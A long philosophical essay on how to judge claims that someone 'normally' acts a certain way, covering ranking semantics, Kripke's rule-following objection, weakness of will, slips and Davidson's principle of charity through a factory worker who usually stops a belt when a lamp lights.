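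These criticisms seem right as objections to a definition, but the foreman can establish relevance by experiment. He lights the lamp at 50 moments chosen at random and compares what the worker does then with what she does at 50 other random moments when it stays dark. Since he chose the moments at random, other influences should be about equally common in both groups, so he doesn't need a list of them. If he does the same with waltzes, he will find no difference and can rule them out as relevant, although this doesn't define "normally".

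Earman and Roberts themselves suggest a modest sense in which a hedged claim can be true. It must hold in an important class of cases, and the methods of the relevant field must not allow anyone to produce violations systematically. By this standard, the foreman is wrong to say that the worker normally stops the belt when the lamp lights if he can make her fail at will by stacking crates in front of the lamp. He has to add "and she can see it". It is less clear whether he must also add "and somebody is watching", since she still stopped the belt 12 times out of 20 when she was alone. In a later paper with Sheldon Smith (2002), they go further and suggest that scientists use such clauses only to point to other, more respectable claims.

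### Ranking situations

Logicians have approached the problem differently, by asking what follows from a claim with "normally" in it. Suppose a colleague's sleeve has caught in the rollers, which clamp shut when the belt stops. The factory trains its workers to let the belt run when this happens until somebody has freed him. The foreman wants to say both that the worker normally stops the belt when the lamp lights and that she normally doesn't when the lamp lights and a colleague is trapped. If "normally" meant "always", both claims could be true only if the lamp never lit while a colleague was trapped.

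They are consistent if we rank situations by how normal they are, with 0 for the most normal. "If A, normally B" is true when B holds in all the most normal situations where A holds.

| Situation with the lamp lit | Rank |
|---|---|
| Nobody is trapped and she stops the belt | 0 |
| Nobody is trapped and she lets it run | 1 |
| A colleague is trapped and she lets it run | 1 |
| A colleague is trapped and she stops the belt | 2 |

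In the most normal situations with a lit lamp, which have rank 0, she stops the belt, so the general claim is true. Only the last two rows matter for the claim about trapped colleagues. In the more normal of these, which has rank 1, she lets the belt run, so this claim is also true.

The ranks in the table follow a method of Daniel Lehmann's, which *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) sets out. A situation is more normal the fewer hedged claims it breaks, with violations of more specific claims compared first. In both situations with rank 1, the worker breaks only the general claim about the lamp. When she stops the belt while a colleague is trapped, she breaks the specific one.

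The philosopher Martin Smith (2007), in *Ceteris Paribus Conditionals and Comparative Normalcy*, uses such an ordering to explain how "normally" differs from a plain "would". Suppose it rained today and the trains weren't running. If it had not rained, we still would not have gone to the cricket, because we had no way to get there. But other things being equal, if it had not rained, we would have gone. The plain conditional is about the dry days most like today, when the trains aren't running either, while the one with "other things being equal" is about the most normal dry days, when they are. Similarly, if a worker's switch is dead, the foreman can say that she wouldn't stop the belt if the lamp lit now, although normally she would.

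This partly answers the charge of emptiness. "She normally stops" is false if she lets the belt run in any of the most normal situations where the lamp is lit, so it isn't true just because of what the words mean. But somebody still has to say which situations are normal. Smith compares his theory to one on which "you ought to confess" means that you confess in the best situations. That theory may be correct, but it doesn't help anyone work out which situations are best. Earman and Roberts similarly object that an earlier proposal of this kind may tell us what hedged claims mean but doesn't show how to test them.

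According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wolfgang Spohn treats the ranks as a record of what a rational person would expect. Smith disagrees with views on which "normally" claims are mainly about our expectations. When I say that this glass would normally break if I dropped it, I am telling you something about the glass. The foreman presumably also wants to say something about the worker, and not only about what would surprise him as foreman.

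### Which inferences survive

Several familiar inferences fail once "normally" is involved. "If the lamp lights, she normally stops the belt" doesn't imply that she normally stops it if the lamp lights and a colleague is trapped. Nor can we always chain two claims together. Suppose that a trapped sleeve normally sets off the lamp, and that she normally stops the belt when the lamp lights. It doesn't follow that she normally stops the belt when a sleeve is trapped, and in this case she normally lets it run.

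Smith notes that even the simplest inference from a "normally" claim fails. If someone normally stops the belt when the lamp lights, and the lamp has just lit, it doesn't strictly follow that she stopped the belt, because the situation may not be a normal one. For the same reason, a single failure to stop the belt never refutes the claim that she normally stops it, though it may be evidence against that claim.

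Still, many rules of logic hold for "normally". Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, set out a system of rules called P. Two of the rules are trivial: if the lamp lights, then normally the lamp lights (*reflexivity*), and we may replace the condition with a logically equivalent one (*left logical equivalence*). *Right weakening* lets us replace a conclusion with a weaker one, so if she normally presses the switch with her left hand, she normally presses it. By the rule *And*, if she normally stops the belt and normally calls the foreman, she normally does both.

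Kraus and his colleagues illustrate the rule *Or* with a party. If the evening will normally be great when John comes, and normally be great when Cathy comes, then it will normally be great when at least one of them comes. *Cautious monotonicity* lets us add a condition that we would normally expect anyway. When the lamp lights, the worker normally stops the belt and normally looks up, so when the lamp lights and she looks up, she normally stops the belt. The rule doesn't let us add the trapped colleague, because normally nobody is trapped when the lamp lights.

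System P is rather too cautious. If the worker normally stops the belt when the lamp lights, the foreman will assume that she normally does so on Tuesdays, but P doesn't let him conclude this, since the lamp's lighting doesn't normally mean that it is Tuesday. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor argue for stronger principles. The central one, *rational monotonicity*, lets us add any condition that we don't normally expect to be false. It isn't unusual for the lamp to light on a Tuesday, so the foreman can draw his conclusion. As *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) explains, Lehmann and Magidor proved that a system of claims obeys both P and this principle exactly when some ranking of situations can represent it.

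We can also read "she normally stops" as a claim about probability. Its uncertainty is then 1 minus the probability that she stops when the lamp lights, and an inference is valid if the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If she stops 94 per cent of the time and calls the foreman 95 per cent of the time, the uncertainties are 6 and 5 per cent, so she does both at least 89 per cent of the time. But colleagues may be trapped only one time in a thousand when the lamp lights, so a 94 per cent rate overall is compatible with her always stopping on those occasions or never stopping.

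The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it remarkable that the probabilities and the rankings lead to the same rules. Logic therefore does not settle what "normally" means. People who mean "most of the time" and people who mean "in the most normal situations" will draw the same inferences from the same premises, though they may disagree about whether the worker normally stops the belt.

### What calls for an explanation

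Smith suspects that normality should not be explained in terms of either frequency or function. In later work, including *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), he connects it with explanation. If a train is normally here by eight and today it isn't, there has to be some explanation, such as a signal fault, whereas an on-time arrival doesn't need one.

That separates what is normal from what is frequent. A ticket in a lottery with a million tickets will almost certainly lose. But if it wins, the win needs no special explanation, since some ticket had to win and each had the same chance. So the win isn't abnormal in Smith's sense. Suppose a device in the factory cuts off the worker's switch at random on 2 per cent of lightings, and this is simply how the factory runs. She would stop the belt 98 per cent of the time, but a failure would need no more explanation than a winning ticket does.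 Carla fails much more often, and each of her failures does need an explanation, which the wiring provides.

The idea also explains the ranks in the table. If the belt keeps running while the lamp is lit, we want to know why, and the trapped colleague is the explanation. If the worker stops the belt on him, we want to know why she did that.

The way people give explanations supports the idea only in part. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2021), in *Inference From Explanation*, ask readers to imagine that Suzy had to pass two exams to get into medical school, and knew one subject well and the other badly. Told that she got in because she "passed anatomy", most of us infer that anatomy was the exam she was likely to fail. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs two causes, but the normal one when either would have been enough. In one of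 these experiments, by Gerstenberg and Icard, people watched ten clips of balls rolling towards two barriers, one of which let a ball through 80 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. They then saw both balls get through and push a third ball through a gate. They credited the ball that had been less likely to get through if the third ball needed both pushes, and the more likely one if a single push was enough.

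These experiments measure which cause people mention, which isn't quite the same as whether they think an event needs explaining. They also don't support one reading of "normally" over the other, because researchers have found these effects both when "normal" means frequent and when it means required by rules.

A harder problem is that what calls for an explanation seems to depend on what we already think the agent is doing. The foreman is puzzled when the belt keeps running, because he thinks the worker is trying to stop it whenever the lamp lights. If he thought she was following some other rule, he might be puzzled when it stopped.

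### Kripke's objection

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem for every attempt to explain meaning in terms of dispositions. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. What makes it true that she meant addition by "plus"? She might have meant "quus", Kripke's name for a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her answers so far fit both functions. Someone who explains meaning in terms of dispositions would reply that she was disposed to answer "125" if asked for 68 plus 57, and that this shows she meant addition.

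But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Some regularly forget to carry when they add long numbers. If people mean whatever function their answers are disposed to fit, such a person is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. To call her answers mistakes, we have to say that *normally*, when nothing interferes, she would give the sum. Kripke objects that "interferes" can only mean "makes her answer differ from the function she meant", and we were trying to explain what makes it true that she meant that function.

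Suppose a worker on the night shift stops the belt whenever the lamp lights, except in the hour before dawn, when she often lets it run. She may be following the rule "Stop when the lamp lights" and making mistakes because she is tired. Or she may be following the rule "Stop when the lamp lights, unless you are tired". If she lets the belt run because she is tired, she breaks the first rule but follows the second.

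The frequency reading doesn't help, because she stops the belt most of the time on either hypothesis. It does even worse with addition, since almost everyone gets long enough sums wrong most of the time. The requirement reading does better with the lamp. The factory's rule makes no exception for tiredness, so she ought to have stopped the belt. But this establishes only what she was meant to do, not what she understood, as Boris shows. It also raises the same question about whoever wrote the rule. Millikan has tried to answer Kripke by appealing to evolutionary history instead of a teacher. That history also contains only finitely many cases, so her answer depends on the claim that only the simpler rule *explains* why past behaviour succeeded.

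Explanation does help the foreman. Before dawn the worker also drops tools and walks more slowly, so tiredness passes Pietroski and Rey's test. If her rule had been "except in the last hour", it would be a coincidence that she let the belt run just when she was dropping things. But the test can't rule out "unless you are tired", because tiredness is part of that rule.

The most promising reply, which Simon Blackburn made in 1984, is to consider more of the worker's dispositions than her first response. When she notices the running belt, she swears and hits the switch. She teaches newcomers the rule without the exception, and she is angry with a colleague who lets his belt run at five in the morning. Someone following the rule with the exception would have no reason to do any of this. The same behaviour gave the foreman evidence that she understood the lamp at all, and it counts heavily in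 favour of the simple rule.

A worker's corrections don't fully answer Kripke, because people also make mistakes when they correct themselves. A tired worker may never notice that the belt is running, and a timid one may "correct" something she did right because a confident colleague tells her to. We would have to count only the corrections she makes under normal conditions, which again requires us to know what is normal. Handfield and Bird objected to the reply that the sources of error merely mask her real disposition, because some of those sources are lasting parts of her. And however many corrections and complaints the foreman collects, a philosopher can invent a rule complicated enough to fit them all.

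The foreman can reasonably ignore such inventions, since they would make no difference to anything he could ever observe. But Kripke asked what makes it true that she follows one rule and not the other, and evidence alone doesn't answer that. We can also accept part of Kripke's point. Perhaps "she normally stops" means something like "she stops when she is acting on her understanding of the lamp". That would be circular as a definition of understanding, but the claim needn't be empty, because there is evidence of what she understands besides her stops, and it could show that the foreman is wrong. If so, he can't first work out what is normal for her and then infer what she understands. When she lets the belt run before dawn, he needs some idea of what she takes the lamp to mean before he can say that anything has gone wrong.

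## Failures to respond, explained and unexplained

When the belt keeps running while the lamp is lit, the foreman sees much the same thing whether the worker overlooked the lamp, reached for a switch that didn't work, or decided to ignore the rule. But the explanation strongly affects which goals and reasons he can still attribute to her.

He also needs to be sure that she failed to do something. Von Wright notes that leaving a thing undone usually takes no effort, and that hardly anyone notices an omission when there was no reason for or against the action. We typically ask why someone did not act when she had the ability, the opportunity and a reason to do so. In *Norms and the meaning of omissive enabling conditions*, Henne, Bello and colleagues describe a 1902 case in which a railway gatekeeper went to lunch without closing his crossing gate. A train hit a horse and cart and killed a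 man, and the jury held that the gatekeeper's failure had caused the death. Any passer-by could also have closed the gate, but it was nobody else's job. Similarly, it is not the visitor's job to stop the belt when the lamp lights, so the foreman has nothing to explain when the visitor stands beside it and leaves it running.

### Sorting the failures

If the worker did have a reason to stop the belt, the foreman can look for evidence of what went wrong.

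| What happened | How the foreman can check | Does she still understand the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| She did not notice the lamp | She stops the belt as soon as someone points at the lamp | Yes, but she did not have the reason on this occasion |
| She did not understand the lamp | She cannot say what she was meant to do, and the rebuke surprises her | No |
| Another reason outweighed it | She names the reason, and stops the belt when that reason is absent | Yes |
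| Something prevented her | She tried the switch, or would have tried it | Yes |
| She slipped | She recognises the mistake when she hears of it, and gets it right at the next attempt | Yes |
| She acted against her own judgement | She thought at the time that she ought to stop the belt, and she could have | Yes |
| She refused | She admits that she knew what to do, and stands by letting the belt run | Yes |

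Forgetting can mean two things here. If she has forgotten what the lamp is for, she no longer understands it, but if pressing the switch just slipped her mind, her understanding is intact. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* helps to separate the two by contrasting an ordinary question, "When did your pains get less?", with an odd one, "When did you stop understanding that word?" People don't usually lose their understanding for half a minute and then get it back, so the foreman should normally suspect first that it slipped her mind.

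The foreman should be a little suspicious that "She understands the lamp" is consistent with nearly everything in the table, because he can rely on these checks only if the worker could fail them. Von Wright says that an obstacle prevents someone from acting only if she would have acted without it. If the worker never reached for the dead switch, and would not have reached for it even with the power on, the power cut explains why the belt could not have stopped but not why she did nothing. So finding a dead switch or a stack of crates is not enough for the foreman to treat a failure as explained.

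The same goes for reasons that outweigh the lamp. Von Wright says that when someone has weighed the reasons for and against, what she does shows which were stronger. So after any failure, it is easy to say that some other reason must have been stronger. The foreman can test this claim once he knows what the other reason was, by seeing what she does when it is absent.

Some obstacles are inside the person. Von Wright describes people who could once do something but have acquired an insurmountable aversion to it, and he thinks they are no longer able to do it. Suppose a worker once got a bad electric shock from the stop switch and cannot bring herself to touch it. She understands the lamp as well as anyone in the factory, but the foreman should not rely on her to stop the belt.

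A failure can also be evidence against some other attribution without casting doubt on her understanding. If she refuses to stop the belt because she would rather finish her cigarette, she clearly knows that the lamp means she should stop it. But the foreman can no longer say that she cares more than anything about keeping people's hands safe.

### Understanding or will

When Teichmann puts a learner's poor compliance down to deficient will instead of deficient understanding, he means that the learner has the wrong priorities, not that he is weak-willed. An example is an adult who breaks promises whenever it suits him and feels no conflict about it. We might say that such a man knows well enough how to keep his word when he wants to impress the boss.

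That suggests changing what the person stands to gain and seeing whether the failures stop. The worker's failures stopped when the supervisor stood beside her. This doesn't prove that her priorities are wrong, because his presence may have kept her alert as well as eager to please, but it makes deficient understanding an unlikely explanation for the 8 failures when she was alone.

Teichmann also notices a difference between rules and words. There are plenty of natural human motives for not doing as one is told, but it takes a rather elaborate story to explain why somebody would *want* to use a word wrongly. If a child regularly says that seven plus five is eleven, we can therefore be fairly confident that she hasn't mastered addition. If she regularly leaves her shoes in the hall, we have learnt much less about whether she understands "You have to put them away". (Even then Teichmann warns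 against jumping to naughtiness, since a child may resist a parent out of self-protection or a craving for love.)

The running belt is more like the shoes. A worker might let it run because she is bored, behind with her packing or annoyed with the foreman. If the foreman wants to know what she understands, he should ask for responses she has no motive to get wrong. He could show her photographs of several belts and ask which should not be running.

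### Acting against one's better judgement

Suppose that when the lamp lights, the worker has one carton left to fill. She thinks she ought, on balance, to stop the belt, but she fills the carton anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes this as acting freely and intentionally against one's judgement of which option is better overall. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this happens. He says nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with his present one. If that were true, then whenever the worker intentionally failed to stop the belt, the foreman could infer that she did not think stopping was better.

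Davidson took up the problem in "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1969). On his definition, the worker acts weakly if she does one thing intentionally, believes she could do another, and judges that, all things considered, the other would be better. This definition excludes accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* describes someone who has decided not to turn on the light while checking on a sleeping baby, but sneezes so violently that his arm hits the switch. He is not weak-willed, because he did what he judged it best not to do only by accident.

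Weakness of will seems to conflict with two plausible principles. First, if people want to do one thing more than another and believe they are free to do either, they will do the one they want more if they do either intentionally. Second, if they judge one thing better, they want to do it more. Together, these principles imply that people who act intentionally always do what they judge better.

Davidson keeps both principles and distinguishes two kinds of judgement. The worker judges it better to stop in view of the lamp, and better to carry on in view of the carton. In view of everything she can think of, she judges it better to stop. Even this last judgement is relative to a set of considerations, and it doesn't logically imply that stopping is better without qualification. Davidson calls an unqualified judgement "all-out", and his two principles are about judgements of this kind. On his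 account, as summarised in *Davidson on Actions* (Li, 2014), a weak-willed person fails to draw the all-out judgement from her judgement about all the considerations and draws a contrary one from a competing consideration. Our worker carries on because she concludes from the carton alone that it is better to do so.

So she has been irrational without contradicting herself. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* quotes the rule she breaks, which Davidson calls the principle of continence. The rule is not to do something intentionally when we judge, on the basis of all the considerations available to us, that an alternative would be better.

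Many philosophers don't accept that the weak-willed person makes the all-out judgement that Davidson assigns to her. Tenenbaum cites David Pears and Michael Bratman as thinking that a person can act even against her all-out judgement. The dispute affects how much an observer can infer. The foreman can at least conclude from an intentional failure that the worker judged it better, all-out, to let the belt run if Davidson is right, but not if Pears and Bratman are.

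Either way, she understands what the lamp is for. She could hardly have judged that it gave her the better reason otherwise, so good evidence of weakness of will is also evidence that she understands. If she says afterwards, "I knew I should have stopped it", that is only fair evidence of weakness of will, because it may just be an apology. Asking a colleague to nudge her the next time the lamp lit would be stronger evidence, because someone who simply cared more about cartons would have no reason to ask.

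People may also be better at responding to reasons than at forming beliefs about them. *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (Safaei 2024) argues that responding to a reason is exercising a kind of know-how, and that a person can do this without believing that she has the reason. Suppose the rollers sound slightly different when a sleeve is caught in them. An experienced worker hears the change and leaves the belt running, although she believes she ought to stop it and cannot say why she doesn't. Safaei treats such a mismatch between judgement and intention as irrational. But she may have been responding to an excellent reason, and a foreman who attributed her behaviour to weakness would not learn that a sleeve was caught.

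### Slips

A person who slips does not think she is doing anything wrong. In *The Argument from Slips*, Santiago Amaya defines a slip as an action contrary to a governing intention. For example, you have just moved house, set off for home after work, and find yourself pulling up outside your old place. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya gives the example of writing the wrong year on a cheque in early January.

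The driver knows where he lives, so the mistake isn't due to ignorance. He isn't tempted by the old house, and he is able to drive to the new one. He isn't acting under a compulsion either, since he isn't fighting an urge and can correct the mistake just by trying again. Amaya adds that people tend to recognise a slip as soon as someone points it out, and that they do not try to justify it. In Anscombe's terms, which Frost (2012) develops into a theory of intentional action, the driver has made a mistake in performance, not in judgement.

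Slips follow patterns. When people substitute one routine for another, the wrong one is usually an old habit. When they say the wrong word, it belongs to the same grammatical category as the right one and is typically related in meaning. For example, people are more likely to call their partner by their child's name than by the president's.

Suppose the factory moved the stop switch from the left of the belt to the right last month. The lamp lights, and the worker presses the button on the left, which now runs the label printer. Only someone who took the lamp as a signal to stop the belt would have reached for the place where the switch used to be, so this failure is evidence for the attribution.

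Amaya argues that slips can show how a person normally works, because they come from the same process that usually produces success. We cannot bring everything we know to mind at once, and when we are tired or doing two things, we rely on habit. Habit usually works well and lets us act without stopping to think, but it is unreliable when circumstances have changed. *Intellectualism about Knowledge How and Slips* supports him on one point, holding that a person's know-how still guides what she does when she slips. Heering (2024), in *Failure and Success in Agency*, similarly argues that people can exercise an ability even when they fail.

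Not every odd failure is a slip, and a slip is harder to identify when a worker just goes on packing than when she presses the wrong button, which gives the foreman an action to examine. Going on as usual can be a slip. Mylopoulos (2021) mentions people who continue along their regular route home when they had planned to stop at the store. But by Amaya's definition, the foreman would have to show that the worker intended to stop the belt and kept packing anyway. If she never noticed the lamp, she formed no such intention on this occasion, so her failure was not a slip. She may not remember whether she noticed it.

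### Failing for no particular reason

The foreman goes back to the two unexplained failures. The worker remembers both. She says she saw the lamp, knew what it meant and had nothing against stopping the belt. She wasn't trying to finish anything, and she didn't reach for the wrong button. She says she doesn't know why she didn't stop it.

Von Wright allows that people sometimes act for no particular reason. He means things that someone does on some occasions and not on others, and that are neither mistakes nor reflexes. We can say that the person might not have done it, but von Wright suspects this means only that neither we nor the person knows why he did it then. He thinks it makes little sense to call such an action either free or unfree. To account for it, we can only look for physical causes of the person's movements. If we find one, we will probably treat the action as a reflex, and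 if we don't, we won't know what to call it.

That is harder to apply to the worker, because she did not make the relevant movement. Von Wright himself holds that omissions normally have no bodily side. A physiologist explaining a twitch could start from the twitch, but to explain why her hand stayed where it was, he would first need to know what usually makes it move to the switch.

When the behaviour is annoying, von Wright suggests asking the person to watch himself in future, which gives him a reason not to do it again. The foreman can ask this of the worker without pretending to know what went wrong. If the failures then stop, the foreman may not mind that he still doesn't know what caused them.

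But if someone very often does things without thinking beforehand and can never connect them with a reason afterwards, von Wright says that we may wonder whether the person is responsible for them, and whether we should count them as reflexes after all. He advises against forcing a clear-cut answer. The *Philosophical Investigations* make a similar point about weighing cheese. If lumps of cheese frequently grew or shrank for no obvious reason, there would be no point in weighing them to fix the price. One strange lump would not make weighing pointless, and two strange failures in 96 clear opportunities are probably not enough to make us wonder whether the worker acts for reasons.

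### Random and systematic mistakes

The pattern of someone's failures matters as well as their frequency. In section 143 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher tries to get a pupil to copy the numerals from 0 to 9. If the pupil writes them in a random order, communication stops there. If he occasionally misplaces one, this differs from the first case in frequency. If he makes a systematic mistake, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we will be tempted to say that he has understood wrong. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between the mistakes we are inclined to call random and those we are inclined to call systematic.

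A pupil who swaps each pair of numerals puts every one in the wrong place. A pupil who gets two of the ten wrong at random scores better, but the teacher knows much better what to say to the one who swaps. She may be able to wean him off swapping as she would a bad habit.

So it matters whether the worker's two failures have something in common. Suppose the lamp was flickering both times, and she thinks a flicker only means a loose bulb. Then she has misunderstood part of the rule, and the foreman can correct her in a sentence. Her 94 stops would not rule out this misunderstanding if the lamp was shining steadily each time. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, discusses a pupil in a later example of Wittgenstein's who has shown that he can add 2 repeatedly for numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to go further, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012.

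Two failures nearly always have something in common. If the lamp lights equally often on each of five working days, two failures have a 1 in 5 chance of falling on the same weekday by accident. If the foreman checks ten unrelated features, each with a 1 in 5 chance of matching, the chance that at least one matches is about 89 per cent. So if the lamp flickered both times, he should test whether the flicker matters by making the lamp flicker a few more times and seeing what she does.

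### Three verdicts on the two failures

Suppose he does this, she stops the belt each time, and no other pattern holds up. There are three things he might reasonably conclude.

He might adopt the *hidden-cause verdict*:

1. The worker understands the lamp, wants to do what it calls for, and was able to do it both times.
2. A person like that stops the belt unless something interferes.
3. Twice she did not stop it.
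4. So something interfered, even though nobody has found it.

He found explanations for the other four failures when he looked, which counts in its favour. If the worker had a reason and an opportunity, von Wright would agree that it is natural to ask why she did nothing.

However, the verdict assumes that she fully understands the lamp, which is the claim the failures were supposed to test. Someone who doubts that claim can accept the second and third steps and reject the first. Von Wright points out that if we are prepared to attribute every failure to interference or a change of mind, it becomes logically necessary that people do what they have decided to do. The foreman would be protecting the claim that she understands in the same way, without the independent evidence that a genuine excuse needs.

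The principle that everything has a cause would not be enough for him, because a cause need not be a defeater. Her failures may well have had causes, and one of them may have been that she never quite grasped what the lamp was for. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, someone insists that there must be a connection in the brain which settles whether a pupil is really reading. Wittgenstein asks what this person knows about it, and suggests that he may just find this form of account very convincing. The foreman may be positing hidden interference for the same reason.

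The *often-enough verdict* avoids looking for anything hidden:

1. To understand the lamp is to respond to it appropriately often enough, and to do such things as explain it and correct others.
2. The worker does these things, and 94 times out of 100 is often enough.
3. Someone can respond often enough and still fail now and then for no reason.
4. So the two failures need no explanation, and the foreman has no ground for doubting that she understands.

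This fits Teichmann's account of learning and the *Philosophical Investigations*, where the pupil must be right often, not just once in a hundred attempts. Von Wright also gives it some support when he complains that assuming every action has a motive is overly "rationalistic". He can consistently still think that her omission calls for an explanation, since it can be sensible to ask a question that turns out to have no answer.

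The weak point is the claim that the failures count for nothing. If one more unexplained failure never counts, it is hard to see how 50 could, yet everyone agrees that a worker who stopped the belt only once in a hundred times would not be responding often enough. A defender can fairly reply that "often enough" is vague, like "bald", and that losing one hair doesn't make a man bald. But that reply is about what the words mean. The foreman is also trying to decide what to expect, and it would be strange for him to ignore 49 failures and then change his mind completely at the fiftieth.

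The *running-total verdict* lets every failure count a little:

1. A worker who understands the lamp is less likely to let the belt run without explanation than one who doesn't.
2. If an observation is less likely when a claim is true than when it is false, it is evidence against the claim.
3. So each unexplained failure should lower the foreman's confidence that she understands.

How far it should lower his confidence is a matter for probability theory, and the answer may be "hardly at all".

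The second step of the foreman's argument is hard to deny, but the first is less secure than it looks. Competent people make slips partly because they can do the job without thinking. An anxious newcomer who has learnt to hit the switch when he sees red, but has no idea why, may stare at the lamp all day and never miss it. If an experienced worker who understands the lamp lapses more often than he does, an occasional lapse is not evidence that she fails to understand it. To make the first step true, the foreman has to say whom he is comparing her with and what kind of failure he means.

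It is also unclear what the foreman would be losing confidence in. If understanding is a global fact about a person, as von Wright thinks, a foreman who could see the full pattern might have nothing left to be uncertain about. But the actual foreman has seen only 100 lightings and had a few conversations, so he can still be wrong about the rest of the pattern.

On balance, the often-enough verdict seems right about whether she understands, provided that she also passes the other tests. The running-total verdict is more useful for predicting the next lighting, because even a worker who understands the lamp perfectly may be less reliable than he had thought. The hidden-cause verdict justifies looking for a cause, but it gives little reason to be sure that there is one.

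He will also act differently depending on which verdict he accepts. Suppose the worker lets the belt run a third time next week, again with no explanation. If he believes in a hidden cause, he will probably put up a camera, write down where she was looking and compare the three occasions. He may find something useful, such as a forklift horn that sounds just as the lamp lights. But if he finds nothing, he will keep looking and never ask whether she understands what the lamp means.

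If he thinks she responds often enough, he will only ask her to watch herself. If she fails often enough to endanger people's hands, he will fit a relay to cut the power when she doesn't, as he might for any competent person. He won't retrain her, because he doesn't think she has anything to learn. If he makes a mistake, it will be letting the failures mount up for months because each seemed too small to matter.

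A foreman who keeps a running total will decide in advance how many unexplained failures to accept before he tests the worker again. If his limit is three, he will now ask her to explain the lamp and teach it to a newcomer, and he may take her off the belt until she has. This could waste a morning and offend her if she is experienced. He would be wise to set a lower limit for someone who started last week.

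## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Suppose the foreman hires a woman whose language nobody else in the factory speaks. When the lamp lights, she usually says "gavo" and stops the belt. He guesses that "gavo" means "the lamp is lit", that she believes what she says, and that she wants to stop the belt whenever the lamp is lit. He can't check any of these guesses separately. If she says "gavo" one day and leaves the belt running, she may want something different that day, or she may have meant something else by the word all along.

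Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for understanding people without knowing in advance what they think or what their words mean. As Glock (2014) explains in *Reasons for Action*, which compares Davidson with Wittgenstein, Davidson thought that we work out what people do, believe, want and mean all together. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that we can hardly attribute complex beliefs and intentions to a speaker unless we can translate her words. So an interpreter has to find one interpretation that makes sense of a speaker's words, beliefs and goals at once, and some of her behaviour won't fit it.

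### Charity

One morning, low sun falls on the red glass, and the new worker says "gavo" although the lamp is dark. The foreman concludes that she has made a mistake, and he is justified because she has said it at the right moment dozens of times. If she had said it at random, he would have no reason to think it meant the lamp was lit, and so no reason to think she was wrong this time.

The main idea behind Davidson's *principle of charity* is that we can recognise an error only against a background of much that is right. An interpreter therefore has to assume that the people he interprets are mostly right and rational. Lander University (2005) quotes a late statement of the principle, in which Davidson says we must see others as "more or less rational creatures mentally inhabiting a world much like our own".

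The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. If the worker wants to stop the belt and believes the switch will stop it, the foreman expects her to press the switch. Correspondence concerns how well her beliefs fit the world. If the lamp lights in front of her, he assumes she believes it is lit, as he would in her place.

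Davidson thinks an interpreter has to be charitable to understand a speaker at all, so charity is not a matter of generosity. A foreman who refused to assume that a new worker was right about anything would have no idea what she was saying, and so could not find fault with it.

Glock objects, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that Davidson is wrong to start from agreement in opinion, because we generally have to understand what people say before we can judge whether it is true. On this view, understanding depends on shared patterns of behaviour, which depend on shared senses, needs and emotions. The foreman probably got his first clue about "gavo" when he saw the new worker look at the lamp and pull her hands back from the rollers, before he had any view about whether her sentences were true. Glock seems right about how interpretation starts, but this doesn't undermine Davidson's point about error,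 because a worker who said "gavo" at random would be just as hard to interpret, however human her reactions were.

### Whether charity hides irrationality

Someone who has to interpret people as rational may judge them rational even when they aren't. A foreman, for example, could think of a sensible reason for every time his worker let the belt run, and following the principle of charity seems to encourage this.

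Psychologists have good evidence that people are irrational in systematic ways. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. Nobody thinks that the digits were a reason to pay more. Yet some philosophers have argued that no experiment could show that people are irrational, because we can't say what people think without assuming that they are rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich sided with the psychologists and argued that these arguments are mistaken (Stich 1985).

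Another American philosopher, Christopher Cherniak, pointed out that nobody has the time or memory to be fully rational. To check that 40 unrelated beliefs were consistent by going through every combination of true and false, the worker would have to consider about a trillion of them. Cherniak proposed that an agent needs only *minimal rationality*, which means doing some, but not necessarily all, of what her beliefs and desires call for. A worker who stops the belt 94 times out of 100 easily meets that condition.

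A defender of Davidson can agree with much of this, because the principle requires people to be only mostly rational. The experiment with the digits itself relies on charity. The psychologists assumed that the participants understood the questions, had some interest in the goods, and meant twenty dollars when they offered twenty dollars. Without these assumptions, they would have had no reason to describe the result as a bias in what people would pay.

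This is a good reply to the charge that a charitable interpreter can never see irrationality, but not to the worry that he will overlook much of it. *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* reports that philosophers widely accept that thought requires rationality, but "by and large" is too vague for the foreman to judge whether 8 failures in 20 are too many. He might do better to expect the worker to make the sort of mistakes he would make in her place. He knows that he drifts off in the afternoon when nobody is around, so he needn't invent a clever reason for her doing the same. But he will then misread a worker whose weaknesses differ from his own.

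### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the assumption of rationality a more practical role. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later work, he treated attributing beliefs and goals as a method of prediction. We can sometimes predict what a thing will do from its physics, which he called the physical stance, or from what somebody designed it to do, as we do with a computer when we assume that it isn't broken. We can also take the *intentional stance*, in which we assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to do given its beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do that.

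The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* says that Dennett sometimes takes the intentional stance even towards a thermostat. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, quotes a passage in which Dennett calls anything an *intentional system* if we can successfully take the stance towards it. The factory's relay might therefore be an intentional system that "wants" the belt to stop when the lamp lights, although we can predict its behaviour just as well from its wiring diagram.

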